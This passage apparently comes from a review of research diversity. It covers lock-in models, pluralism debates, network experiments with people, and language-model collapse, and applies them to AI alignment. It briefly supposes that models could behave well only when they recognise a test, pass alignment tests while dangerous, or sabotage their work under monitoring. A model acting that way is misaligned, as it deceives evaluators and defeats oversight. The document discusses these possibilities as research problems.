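where *c* is the strength of increasing returns. Suppose a scientist rates standard A at 0.5 and standard B at 0.8, and A has 70% of the output. If *c* is 0.5, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.95, so she contributes to B. If *c* is 1, A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.1, so she joins the majority.

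In a large community with only these two standards, a small accidental lead can grow or fade. If scientists look only at the previous round and A is ahead by *x* (its share minus B's), its lead in the next round is 2*cx* − *c*²*x*². Starting from a 55–45 split, A's share changes as follows:

| *c* | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 74% | 93% | 94% |
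| 1 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

When *c* is 1 and everyone uses A, even a scientist who rates A at 0 and B at 1 gains nothing by leaving.

De Langhe and Greiff simulated 500 scientists and five standards. With *c* at 1, all the scientists converged on one standard after 66 rounds on average. When scientists grew attached to standards they had already worked with, they still converged, but it took roughly 390 to 520 rounds. With *c* below 1, retirement kept the community flexible. In one run with *c* at 0.75, the leading standard attracted more than 40% of the scientists and later lost its lead.

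They recommend making it easier to move between standards, for instance by teaching students several approaches or at least the history of their discipline. This keeps some of the benefits of a large shared standard, but the extra teaching takes time away from training in the dominant approach. Kuhn considered that training immensely effective despite its narrowness.

### How a field can settle on the worse method

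In De Langhe and Greiff's model, no standard is inherently better than another, so the model can't show that a community has chosen badly. The economist Brian Arthur studied the same process with technologies that can be better or worse. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows that people who each make the best choice available to them can still end up with the inferior technology.

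Suppose method A is worth 10 units to its first user and gains 0.1 with each user, while method B starts at 8 and gains 0.3. The first researcher chooses A, which makes it worth 10.1 to the second, so she and everyone after her choose A too. After 100 users, A is worth 20 to the next person. If those 100 people had used B instead, it would be worth 38, since B matches A at ten users each and gains more with every user after that. But nobody has used B, so it is still worth 8. A funder would have to offer the next researcher more than 12 units to choose B, and this amount grows with every new user of A.

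When researchers have different needs, the order in which they arrive can decide which method wins. Suppose half of them value method A at 10 and method B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. They arrive in random order, and each new user raises a method's value by 0.1 for everyone. At first, all of them choose their own favorite. Once one method leads by more than 20 users, its lead is worth more than the two-unit difference in preference, and everyone chooses it from then on. Arthur shows that one method eventually takes over with probability one. In this example, that takes 441 researchers on average.

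Arthur's best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor arranged to stop early typewriters from jamming. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, dispute that the keyboard is a clear case of lock-in to something worse, and they raise similar doubts about the victory of VHS over Beta videotapes. They distinguish three situations that people tend to confuse:

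- An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm.
- People later regret the choice, but they could not have known better at the time.
- A better choice was known and feasible, and people still failed to make it.

Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it is very hard to demonstrate. They also point out that people who see a loss have a reason to try to escape it.

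This is a good objection to finding lock-in wherever something old survives. It has less force for research, because a field that drops an approach early, as communities in Zollman's model do, is partly responsible for not knowing whether that approach was better. Arthur's model also assumes that nobody owns the technologies. That assumption is doubtful for videotape formats but fairly accurate for most research approaches, so no owner would profit by paying people to try a neglected one. That leaves large laboratories and funders to pay for it, as with Kitcher's methods that need a critical mass.

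Lock-in may also end on its own. In *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), scientists can start new theories, and the easy questions within an old theory run out. The value of contributing to a theory is *A*^α/*P*, where *A* is the number of people working on it, *P* is the number of contributions they have made, and α measures the benefit of working together. A new theory has a value of 1. If α is 2 and each scientist makes one contribution per round, the value of a theory shared by ten scientists falls to 1 after ten rounds, while with 100 scientists this takes 100 rounds.

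In this model, no theory can dominate forever, but a larger community can stay with one for much longer. The model also assumes that the rewards for contributing fall as the interesting questions run out. If journals and funders keep rewarding small additions to a popular approach, researchers may stay with it long after it has stopped being useful.

### Whether fragmentation slows progress

Physics has a widely accepted body of theory and has progressed quickly, while sociology has competing schools and has progressed more slowly. It isn't obvious whether agreement leads to progress or progress leads to agreement. In *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015) used a simulation to find out which explanations could account for this pattern.

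In the model, 100 scientists move across a two-dimensional plane of possible answers, with the true answer at the center. Each scientist's position is her current answer, and she has her own direction and speed. Research results pull her toward the truth, random noise changes her course, and she partly adopts the average direction of colleagues whose answers are within a certain distance of hers.

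The scientists started in a square with sides of length 1. When each listened to everyone within a radius of at least 0.15, they almost always agreed on an answer near the truth. When the radius was much smaller, they split into schools that often stayed far from it. Members of a school end up moving in the same direction, and the school stops where the pull of the truth balances that shared motion. When two schools merge, their directions partly cancel, and the truth can pull them closer to it.

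Balietti and colleagues then varied the number of schools a community started with. Communities with more schools took longer to get three-quarters of their members close to the truth, especially when the scientists listened only to near neighbors. Starting farther from the truth had almost no effect on how fragmented a community became. In this model, then, fragmentation slows progress rather than the other way around.

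This somewhat supports convergence, but the model has one true answer, and research results pull everyone toward it whatever they believe. In Zollman's model, by contrast, researchers can stop getting evidence about the better method. When Balietti and colleagues made the pull toward the true answer much weaker, one community agreed on an answer far from it. Alignment researchers could do the same, because they may be unable to run the decisive tests.

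The simulation also supports listening to other schools more than it supports having only one. Random departures from the group's direction helped, and Balietti and colleagues name social interaction and disagreement among peers as the two main drivers of progress. The harm came from scientists who ignored anyone with a very different answer. This is relevant to AI safety, where some groups rarely cite one another.

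### Sharing measures without sharing a theory

Researchers can share measures and methods while disagreeing about theory, but psychologists share few measures. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) reports that psychologists use most measures only once or twice. One database has 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". Researchers also drop questions from existing tests or change the scoring, often without reporting it. Two studies of job satisfaction may therefore have measured different things, and researchers cannot safely combine their results.

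Psychology is not settling on common measures either. In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) examined about 30 years of records and found that psychologists introduce thousands of new constructs (the traits or states they try to measure) and measures each year, and that the field is becoming more fragmented.

In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (2024), Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues reply that much of this variety is useful. A questionnaire may need different wording for people of another age or culture, and rival theories of psychopathy need different tests. Using several measures also shows whether a finding is robust, since a result that disappears after a small change in the questionnaire was doubtful to begin with. Their best example is general mental ability, for which psychologists have many tests that largely agree.

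But that agreement is informative only because people compared the tests. A measure that one team uses once provides no such check. Both groups support an open repository of measures, which would make comparison easier without requiring everyone to use the same test. Neither group shows how much faster psychology would progress with fewer measures.

Shared benchmarks can help an unpopular approach. Since 1994, protein researchers have held a regular contest to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. Any team can enter with any method. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by such a wide margin that researchers could see it worked whether or not they shared its makers' assumptions. In the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs, a neural network had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best team. Most computer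 vision researchers had favored other methods, but within a few years neural networks dominated the field.

In both the protein contest and ImageNet, a shared measure came first and allowed methods to compete, but it covered only part of the problem. The protein contest mainly scored the final folded shape, not how the protein gets there or how it moves. An image classifier could do well on ImageNet partly by recognizing backgrounds, and then fail when an object appeared somewhere unusual. Once a whole field works toward one score, people have less reason to study what the score omits. In alignment, a benchmark could reward models that behave well only when they recognize a test, so even if researchers all agreed on which tests to use, they would need several different ones.

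## Temporary diversity against permanent pluralism

A field that pursues several approaches has to decide when to stop, if ever. Kitcher and Zollman treat variety as a means of finding the right answer, which a community can give up afterward. Other philosophers defend scientific pluralism, the view that a field should keep several approaches permanently, even when one is clearly ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) explains the difference using the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's terms. Under "competitive" pluralism, rival explanations coexist only until scientists can tell which is right, while under "compatible" pluralism they can coexist permanently, because each explains part of something too complex for any one of them to explain fully.

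### The case for letting variety end

The best argument for making diversity temporary is that maintaining it reduces a field's output. Suppose a fifth of a field uses a method that produces half as much as the leading one. The field then loses a tenth of its possible output. The work on the weaker method provides useful information only until everybody knows which method is better. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that in medicine the loss may fall on patients. The research ethics principle of equipoise allows doctors to enroll patients in a trial only while they are uncertain which treatment is better.

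Variety that lasts too long can also turn into polarization. Wu and O'Connor describe a model by Gabriel and O'Connor in which researchers with confirmation bias are more likely to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. Mildly biased communities found the better option more often than unbiased ones, because they were slower to give up on either. More strongly biased communities split into groups that each listened only to evidence for their own side, so they kept their variety but no longer learned from it.

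Outsiders can exploit the variety too. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Asbestos does damage the lungs, so the research could be sound and still serve the companies' purpose. Wu and O'Connor also cite work by Holman and Bruner showing that when scientists use many methods, a company can get the results it wants without corrupting any scientist, by funding those whose methods already tend to produce them.

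These are good reasons to stop after testing the options, but someone has to judge when the testing is finished. The philosophers Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos argued about whether to set a time limit for a struggling theory. *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (Shaw, 2018) reports Feyerabend's answer that a theory needs breathing space to develop, whether it is old or new. A field with a limited budget can't fully accept this argument, because then no theory would ever lose its funding. But the argument does show that any cutoff date is partly arbitrary.

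### Failures that only a rival can reveal

Feyerabend's main argument for permanent variety comes from letters he wrote in 1961 and 1962 to Kuhn, his colleague at Berkeley, who was finishing *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn thought that researchers who agree on a paradigm are especially good at discovering its failures because their expectations are so precise. Feyerabend replied that they discover only some of its failures. He thought that many important tests of a theory would never occur to anyone who didn't have a rival theory in mind (Chang, 2024, *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*).

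Feyerabend's example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. The established theory of heat described quantities such as temperature and pressure without specifying what heat was made of. According to its second law, heat in a liquid at a uniform temperature cannot keep producing motion. The jiggling breaks this law on a very small scale, but nobody could measure the heat and work involved for a single particle. In the rival kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, which would constantly knock the particles about. Albert Einstein used this theory in 1905 to predict how far the particles should drift, and experimenters then confirmed the prediction.

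Chang notes that one could dispute Feyerabend's history. Robert Brown had described the motion in 1827, so people could see it without the kinetic theory. But they needed that theory to know what to measure, and to recognize that this curiosity was evidence against a successful theory.

Kuhn could reply that a field can wait to look for rivals until its paradigm is in trouble. Feyerabend asked where those rivals would come from if everyone had spent decades working on one paradigm. Chang reads Feyerabend as answering that scientists should maintain a bank of diverse ideas. Feyerabend also claimed that he could find no historical crisis that scientists had reached solely or almost solely by pursuing the dominant paradigm. If he is right, even Kuhn's revolutions depend on people whom normal science would have discouraged.

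The argument supports keeping rival theories that make different predictions. It gives much less support to keeping rivals that merely describe the same results in other words, and it doesn't show how many people each rival needs. Keeping a bank of ideas might require only a few people who know the old theory well enough to work out what it predicts.

Helen Longino makes the related argument in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behavior is evidence that the hormone causes the behavior only if one assumes that hormones regulate such behavior rather than merely accompany it. Colleagues who don't share an assumption can criticize it, but if everyone holds it, nobody challenges it, and its survival may make it look better supported than it is. Longino therefore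 wants communities to be open to criticism from outside.

A defender of temporary diversity can accept this and still object that outside critics require far fewer resources than a permanent rival program. That may be true for an assumption anyone can question without doing research, but a useful critic of a technical assumption probably needs experience working with an alternative.

### Different theories for different aims

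Longino also argues that one process may have several correct accounts that do not fit together. To measure how genes contribute to an organism's development, biologists hold its environment constant, so they learn nothing about the environment's contribution. Those who vary the environment and hold the genes constant have the opposite problem. Longino thinks nobody can decide in advance whether one model or many will describe a process, so an account of knowledge shouldn't assume either.

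Chang goes further and recommends cultivating several "systems of practice" in every field. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) lists the benefits Chang expects. A field can keep alternatives in case one system fails, use different theories for different parts of its subject (as physicists do with classical and quantum mechanics), and satisfy aims that no single system could. The systems can also compete, and researchers working in one can borrow from another, as Lavoisier did when he used Priestley's experimental results.

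Chang's main historical case is phlogiston, which he thinks chemists abandoned too soon. Phlogiston chemists and their rivals each had good solutions to the problems they considered important, and in his view neither side was clearly better overall. He suggests that continued work on phlogiston chemistry could have sped up the study of energy and electricity in the nineteenth century.

Kusch replies that chemists had very good reasons to switch, including reasons to trust colleagues who had seen Lavoisier's experiments. In France, 45 authors had accepted the central claims of Lavoisier's chemistry by 1789 and another 24 publicly supported them in the 1790s, while only six kept resisting. Real chemists may therefore have faced a less evenly balanced choice than the one Kitcher invented.

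Kusch also doubts that there was a single phlogiston system to preserve. Some chemists identified phlogiston with an inflammable gas that they could weigh, while Chang's argument about electricity works only if it was a weightless fluid. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on links between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his research better. Phlogiston would have led to faster progress only if someone had kept the right version going and noticed what it was good for. This is a problem for permanent pluralism generally. Historians can identify the neglected version that would have been useful, but a field choosing in advance would have to fund many versions to be reasonably sure of including it.

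Chang's more modest proposal is "tolerant pluralism", under which each group may be as single-minded as Kuhn wanted, provided that no group suppresses the others. He prefers "interactive pluralism", in which the groups also learn from one another. One of Feyerabend's examples is special relativity, which came out of a conflict between electromagnetic theory and Newton's mechanics. Under either kind, the groups must still share limited money, and Chang says only that democracies know how to divide resources "imperfectly yet reasonably".

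### One best answer, and the cost of coming back

Much of this dispute is about what kind of problem researchers have. If two drugs treat the same disease and one works better for everybody, doctors need both only until they know which. A road map and a geological map of the same region can both be accurate, so nobody expects one to replace the other.

Many cases are harder to classify. Mitchell gives the example of protein structure, which physicists, chemists and biologists model in different ways. She thinks these models can inform one another but will never merge into one. *How pluralistic is pluralism really?* accepts that scientists should use a variety of models in the short term, but holds that the long-term goal is a unified understanding. The two positions have the same implications for research until someone proposes to close a line of work.

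A problem can seem to have one best answer when it doesn't. Wu and O'Connor imagine that doctors compare drugs A and B, find that B is worse and stop studying it. If B would have worked extremely well in combination with another therapy, they will never find out. B was worth studying further even though the doctors were right that it was worse on its own, much as a mediocre approach on a rugged landscape can be one step away from an excellent one. Wu and O'Connor concede that problems like this call for more variety, over a longer time, than Zollman's models suggest, and that people working at the edge of knowledge often can't tell which kind of problem they have.

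How long to continue a losing approach then depends on the consequences of having to restart it. Suppose a field could keep five people on the approach, and each year there is a 5% chance that the field will turn out to need it. On average the need arises after 20 years, so dropping the approach saves about 100 person-years. Dropping it makes sense if those savings outweigh the work of restarting and any harm done while people rebuild what they lost. If the need is likely to be urgent, that harm may be greater than the work of restarting.

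Theories are often easy to revive because the papers survive. In *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, Chang describes "reviving abandoned alternatives" as one way for historians and philosophers to add variety to science. Laboratory methods are harder to revive. Wu and O'Connor contrast computer modeling of social behavior, where switching topics takes relatively few resources, with brain imaging, where it can take expensive equipment and long retraining. So a field can reasonably close a line of mathematical work sooner than one that depends on trained teams and special instruments.

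The 5% estimate is the weak point in this calculation. If Feyerabend is right, evidence that a field needs an abandoned approach may come only from people still working on it. Researchers who have all moved to the leading approach would underestimate the chance that the abandoned one will be needed. This favors keeping at least a small team on it for longer than the calculation suggests, though it can't justify keeping every approach forever.

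For alignment, the two questions can have different answers. Researchers could find out whether a certain kind of monitoring catches a model that is sabotaging its work, and then stop arguing about it. But the three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish are different aims, and no experiment will show that only one of them matters.

### Why researchers explore too little on their own

Wu and O'Connor point out that a community could explore as a sensible lone gambler does, by having a few laboratories work on the less promising options and report to everyone else. Researchers could all agree about which option looks best, and none would have to be stubborn, biased or badly informed.

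Researchers left to themselves have little reason to try a method that looks less promising. Suppose a researcher who tries it gives up one unit of results, and what she learns is worth 0.2 units to each of the 20 people in her field, including her. The trial is worth four units to the field but only 0.2 to her, so she would rather have someone else do it. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, studied this free-rider problem by simulating scientists who try an apparently worse option with some small probability. They found that the best rate of exploration for each scientist is generally lower than the best rate for the community, and concluded that institutions can sometimes improve science by encouraging unpopular, risky work.

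People who fund exploration may do plenty of it when they can use the results themselves. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) examined nearly a million experimental trials by structural biology laboratories, covering more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015. An earlier version of the study, *Exploit or Explore?*, found that these laboratories explored extensively. This finding fits the free-rider explanation, since a laboratory with many projects can apply what it learns from one to the next. It doesn't show that rival laboratories would explore for one another's benefit.

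### Methods that Wu and O'Connor reject

Wu and O'Connor compare several ways to keep researchers from agreeing too soon. They reject Zollman's suggestion that researchers communicate less. Organizers could hold fewer conferences and journals could publish more slowly, but on an easy problem this would delay everyone for almost no benefit, and on a hard one, it could leave the field permanently divided. It would also weaken the norm that academic scientists share their results.

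They make an exception for short periods of isolation. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced the first image of a black hole, worked separately and with different methods before comparing their pictures. Because the teams hadn't influenced one another, their agreement was better evidence that the image was right. The isolation had a planned end, and it preserved different tests of the same thing, whereas Zollman's networks preserve different theories.

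Stubbornness and confirmation bias also help in some models, but Wu and O'Connor do not recommend encouraging either. Real communities have polarized over questions of fact, and stubborn dissenters can damage public trust in science. Such traits are also hard to change, and nobody knows how to encourage them enough to help a field without splitting it. These findings are more useful as a warning that training scientists to be less biased could have the side effect of making them abandon losing approaches sooner.

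In a model by Fazelpour and Steel, moderate distrust between two groups improves learning because each group is slower to follow the other, but too much distrust is harmful. Fazelpour and Steel use the model to argue for communities with members from different social groups, where some distrust may already exist. Wu and O'Connor support the recommendation but warn against reading it as advice to preserve the distrust.

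### Support for researchers whom others ignore

Wu modeled a community in which a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalized group, while the marginalized group listens to everyone. The dominant researchers have less evidence, so they keep testing doubtful options longer. The marginalized researchers see all those tests and are more likely to reach the truth. They may still get little credit, and the dominant group may never find out that it is wrong.

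Wu and O'Connor think the variety falls far short of justifying the injustice. They recommend promoting the work of marginalized researchers so that everyone can benefit from their findings. That is sensible, but the model supports it as a way to spread knowledge, not to preserve variety. If everyone listened to everyone from the start, the community would share results as fully as the researchers in Zollman's model, who agree too early as a result. The better argument for variety is that people with different backgrounds may think of different hypotheses. Bandit models cannot show this because they start with a fixed list of options.

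Another of Wu's models has the same structure but concerns companies that read published research and keep their own results secret. The companies reach the truth more often, at the expense of everyone else. Wu and O'Connor therefore want laws or patent rules that make companies share their findings, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to do the research. This would affect much of science, since businesses carry out 75% and fund 72% of research and development in the United States.

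### Reserved funds and lotteries

Wu and O'Connor's preferred method is for funders to spend most of their money on the most promising approaches and reserve a smaller share for the others. This comes closest to what a good gambler would do, and all the results can stay public. Funders can reserve more when getting the right answer matters most and less when the field needs a decent answer quickly. If a field has several funders, they would have to coordinate, for instance by having one support what another neglects.

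Long-term grants suit this purpose where switching approaches is difficult, because the same laboratory can stay with the unpopular approach while others come and go. Its researchers are less likely to discover anything, so Wu and O'Connor think it may be fair to compensate them. Designing the compensation is hard because, as Gross and Bergstrom explain in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), outsiders often can't tell whether a researcher whose project failed took a sensible risk or didn't work very hard. Rewarding only success makes people work hard on safe projects, while rewarding failure as well makes them more willing to take risks but also makes it easier to do very little.

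A funder who reserves money for less promising work also has to decide which proposals deserve it, and experts often disagree. Shaw reports that attempts to improve peer review had raised the reliability of reviewers' ratings only to 0.47, on a scale where researchers normally want at least 0.8. Reviewers also tend to prefer safe and familiar projects. Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest lotteries for some grants. In the usual design, reviewers reject the clearly bad proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. A weighted lottery would favor the approaches reviewers prefer but still give the others some chance.

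Suppose 60 proposals pass the first review, six of them for an unpopular approach, and there is money for 20. If reviewers rank those six at the bottom, none gets funded. In an unweighted lottery, two of them win on average, and the chance that at least one wins is 92%. But each laboratory has only a one-in-three chance per round, so its chance of winning three rounds in a row is 4%. Lotteries are good at letting unusual ideas in, but a field worried about losing hard-won skills would do better with long-term grants, because lotteries are bad at keeping a particular team together.

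The first review can also undo some of the lottery's benefit. Wu and O'Connor cite Lee and colleagues, who warn that this kind of lottery may perpetuate the funding gap between Black and white scientists in the United States, because the gap already exists in the preliminary scores. Similarly, an unpopular approach could be excluded from the lottery if reviewers think it falls below the bar.

Wu and O'Connor would use lotteries only where a field has time to explore and informed people disagree about what is promising. Shaw, following Feyerabend, gives a more general reason for using them. If nobody can predict what a line of research will be worth, Kitcher's and Strevens's models, which distribute researchers according to each program's chance of success, rely on knowledge that nobody has. Shaw's view seems too pessimistic about familiar methods with long records, but it is a fair objection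 to fine distinctions between new approaches with hardly any record.

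## Experiments with groups of people and of AI agents

In the network and landscape models, communities lose variety because the modeler makes each simulated researcher follow whatever looks best. Experimenters have tested whether real people do the same by giving groups of volunteers a problem and controlling whose results each person could see. Less contact helped in most of these experiments, but the opposite was true in a large one.

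### Guessing numbers and searching a map

In Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, participants guessed numbers and received scores that their network neighbors could also see. In one experiment with two equally good answers, group members tended to gather around the same one. Two further experiments varied the problem. Networks of close-knit local groups did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-distance links did better on those that needed less.

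Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested groups of 16 people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). Each group was connected by one of eight networks and searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot. The networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the map had many peaks, which was supposed to favor networks that spread it slowly.

### Discoveries that have to be combined

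In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave students a problem with two separate paths of discovery. Players tried to cure a virtual virus by combining ingredients three at a time, starting with six ingredients. Of the 56 possible combinations, one produced a new ingredient, A1, and another produced B1. A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. A player needed both A3 and B3 to get further.

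The 144 students played in groups of six, with 72 trials each. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each trial. Derex and Boyd split each of the other groups into three pairs, which could not see one another's work for the first 36 trials. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials at a time.

| Ingredients discovered | Fully connected groups | Groups split into pairs |
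|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead early, but they stopped improving on their best remedy after only 35 trials on average. When someone discovered a useful ingredient, players adopted it within two trials almost 70% of the time. By then, starting on the other path would have lowered their scores for a while, so nobody did.

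Five of the split groups also failed. In three of them, all the pairs had taken the same path, so they had nothing to combine. That is about what chance would produce, since three pairs choosing between two paths at random would all pick the same one a quarter of the time. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different paths, but after the visits they all switched to the more successful one. Separation therefore helps only if the teams go in different directions and don't abandon their own work as soon as they see something better. A funder could improve on chance by assigning each team a direction.

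Derex and Boyd designed a task that required people to combine discoveries, so their experiment can't show how often real problems require this. It does show that when a problem requires it, people who see everything their colleagues do can drop a line of work they will need later.

### Data scientists with a leaderboard

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, used a task closer to real research. They recruited 180 people with statistical training to build predictive models. In one problem, participants predicted a large company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include, which allowed 16,384 models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model.

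In each of the eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting models. Seven trials used groups of ten, and one used groups of 20. In one group, everyone was connected to everyone else and saw the four best models. In the other, participants formed a ring, and each saw only the models of their four nearest neighbors.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than the average model in the rings. But 64% of the members of the fully connected groups had immediately copied the best model available, so most of them were now working from the same model. In all eight trials, the ring found a better model than the fully connected group, which would happen about once in 256 times if the network made no difference. The rings found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did.

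People in the two networks tried new models equally often, but those in the rings started from more varied models and discovered 36% more distinct ones. A field can therefore lose variety even if its researchers spend as much time exploring as before.

Brackbill and Centola designed the experiment to follow the assumptions of Lazer and Friedman's simulation. If a participant tried a model that scored worse, the software notified her and restored her previous one. A real researcher can spend a year on an approach that looks worse because she thinks it will improve. The result therefore applies best where people are under pressure to show constant improvement, as Brackbill and Centola note. They suggest that organizations could reward some people for holding different, even inferior, solutions, or could hold fewer meetings and use smaller working groups.

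### Sharing opinions instead of results

Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), in *The kind of group you want to belong to*, studied groups that estimated facts. In two experiments, groups in which everyone saw everyone's answers did worse than groups connected in a small-world network, where people have a few contacts but are only a few steps from everyone else.

Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Belief Revision Dynamics in a Group Context*, describe how the small-world groups worked. The 38 participants, Swedish students in groups of 7 to 13, answered ten questions such as what percentage of Sweden is farmland. After answering alone, each student saw the answers of two to five others and could revise her own. They repeated this for seven rounds.

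These students couldn't explore, because nobody received any new evidence about Swedish farmland. The advantage of limited contact must come from somewhere else, and Jönsson and colleagues explain it with equations that relate a group's accuracy to the diversity of its answers. A standard version is

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers

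Suppose the right answer is 20% and two people answer 10% and 34%. Their average is 22%, so its squared error is 4. This equals the average of their individual squared errors (148) minus the variance of their answers (144). If both people then adopt 22%, each is much more accurate, but their average is no better than before. If one persuades the other to say 34%, the squared error of their average rises to 196. Contact makes a group's average more accurate only if it reduces the average individual squared error by more than it reduces the variance.

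The students were also harder to influence than most models assume. Volzhanin and colleagues tested six rules for predicting a person's next answer, such as taking the median of the visible answers or averaging the person's own answer with the others'. The most accurate rule was that people would not change their answer. In Derex and Boyd's game, by contrast, players could see how well each remedy worked, and they quickly copied good ones. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but people may converge faster when they can see how well something works than when they can see only opinions. If so, a field that adopts a common benchmark could lose variety faster than one that argues over informal judgments.

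Wu and O'Connor list the studies by Mason, Jones and Goldstone and by Jönsson and colleagues as having findings similar to Derex and Boyd's. Limited contact helped in some cases in all three studies, but only Derex and Boyd's groups needed to preserve two lines of work. In the number-guessing study, wider contact was better on some problems.

### Why the results conflict

Derex and Boyd think the shape of the problem explains why their result differs from Mason and Watts's. On Mason and Watts's map, a person stuck on a low peak could jump to any other spot and might land somewhere better. In the remedy game, players could not make the best combinations until someone had made the earlier discoveries, and a player who left a well-developed path lost points. Brackbill and Centola's participants could change only one variable at a time unless they copied someone.

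That can't be the whole explanation, because people in the 2008 experiments could also change their guesses freely, and local groups still did better on some problems. But it suggests that agreeing early does less harm where researchers can easily start again with a different approach.

The way people copy also matters. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups on ten networks. Well-connected networks did better when members adopted the most common solution they saw, and sparser ones did better when members copied the best performer, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*. A likely reason is that one member's early success can't spread through the group if the others wait until a solution is common before adopting it.

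*The Spread of Beliefs in Partially Modularized Communities* (Goldstone, Dubova and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in a simulation. If nine of a person's contacts hold an opinion worth 1 and three hold an opinion worth 2, adding up the values favors the popular opinion by 9 to 6, while averaging them favors the better one by 2 to 1. More contact between communities helped when people added the values and hurt when they averaged them. Individual choices were partly random, so an opinion's popularity was useful evidence of its value.

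*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models groups whose members have different skills and can either copy a neighbor's solution or develop one together. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of people working alone. Sparse networks did better when members mostly copied, while highly connected networks did better when members mostly collaborated. Reducing contact would therefore be a mistake in a field whose members use it mainly to solve problems together.

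Finally, which group wins can depend on when the experiment ends. The fully connected groups led early in both the remedy game and the modeling contest, so a shorter version of either could have favored full sharing.

### From an hour to a career

Derex and Boyd allowed about 30 seconds per trial, so their game took about 36 minutes. If each trial were a six-month research project, the pairs would have worked in isolation for 18 years before the first visit. The experiment can't show whether two years of separation would be long enough in a real field, or whether 18 would be too long.

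Participants also lost very little by being isolated, because they could copy a remedy or a statistical model perfectly in seconds and nobody forgot how to make one. Derex and Boyd point out that small isolated groups outside the laboratory are more likely to lose skills and slower to produce new ideas. They expect an intermediate level of contact to be best, but they can't determine that level from their data.

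Mason, Suri and Watts (2014), in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, analyzed 571 experiments conducted over two years. Players became less generous with experience in a standard game where they could contribute to a common fund. Exploring an unpromising approach is also partly a contribution to everyone else, so first-time players in a laboratory may be more willing to do it than researchers who know how their field rewards people, although the game itself was not a search problem.

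The most serious limitation for alignment is that the scores in the remedy game and the modeling contest measured exactly what participants were supposed to improve. An alignment researcher may have only a test that a dangerous model could pass, in which case a sparse network might just help the field find better ways to pass the test. The experiments are still good evidence about cause and effect, because the experimenters controlled the networks and the groups worked on the same problems. They show that people will abandon useful variety when a colleague's early success is easy to see and copy, even when nobody has a career at stake.

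### Groups of AI models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of language models trained on their own output degrades less than a single model does. They divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and trained each model on its share. The models then generated new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided among the models as training data for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models could still predict real text.

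One model trained on everything did best over the first two or three rounds but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, a set of four models did best on average. The set of 16 started out worst and improved over time, and in a 20-round run the best number of models kept rising. A single model deteriorated more when it was larger. Mixing in 10% real text at each round helped, but having several models helped more.

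As in the human experiments, the arrangement that was best at first was worse later. But the later improvement came from having several separately trained models, not from less contact between them, since each received a random share of all the models' output. The test also measured whether the models retained what people had already written, not whether they could discover anything or solve a problem as agents.

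The results from human groups may not apply to teams of AI agents. Hodel and West cite research showing that today's large models produce broadly similar outputs, whether the outputs come from the same model or different ones. Suppose three separate teams of AI agents played the remedy game, each with a 90% chance of choosing path A. All three would take the same path 73% of the time, compared with 25% if each team tossed a coin. As AI systems take on more research, separating teams of similar agents may therefore preserve much less variety than separating teams of people, unless someone gives the agents different starting points.

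## What publication records show about concentrated fields

Publication records can show whether concentrated fields change less or make more mistakes, but something other than concentration may explain any difference.

### Large fields and their leading papers

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analyzed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects to find out whether a field that publishes more papers replaces its leading ones more often.

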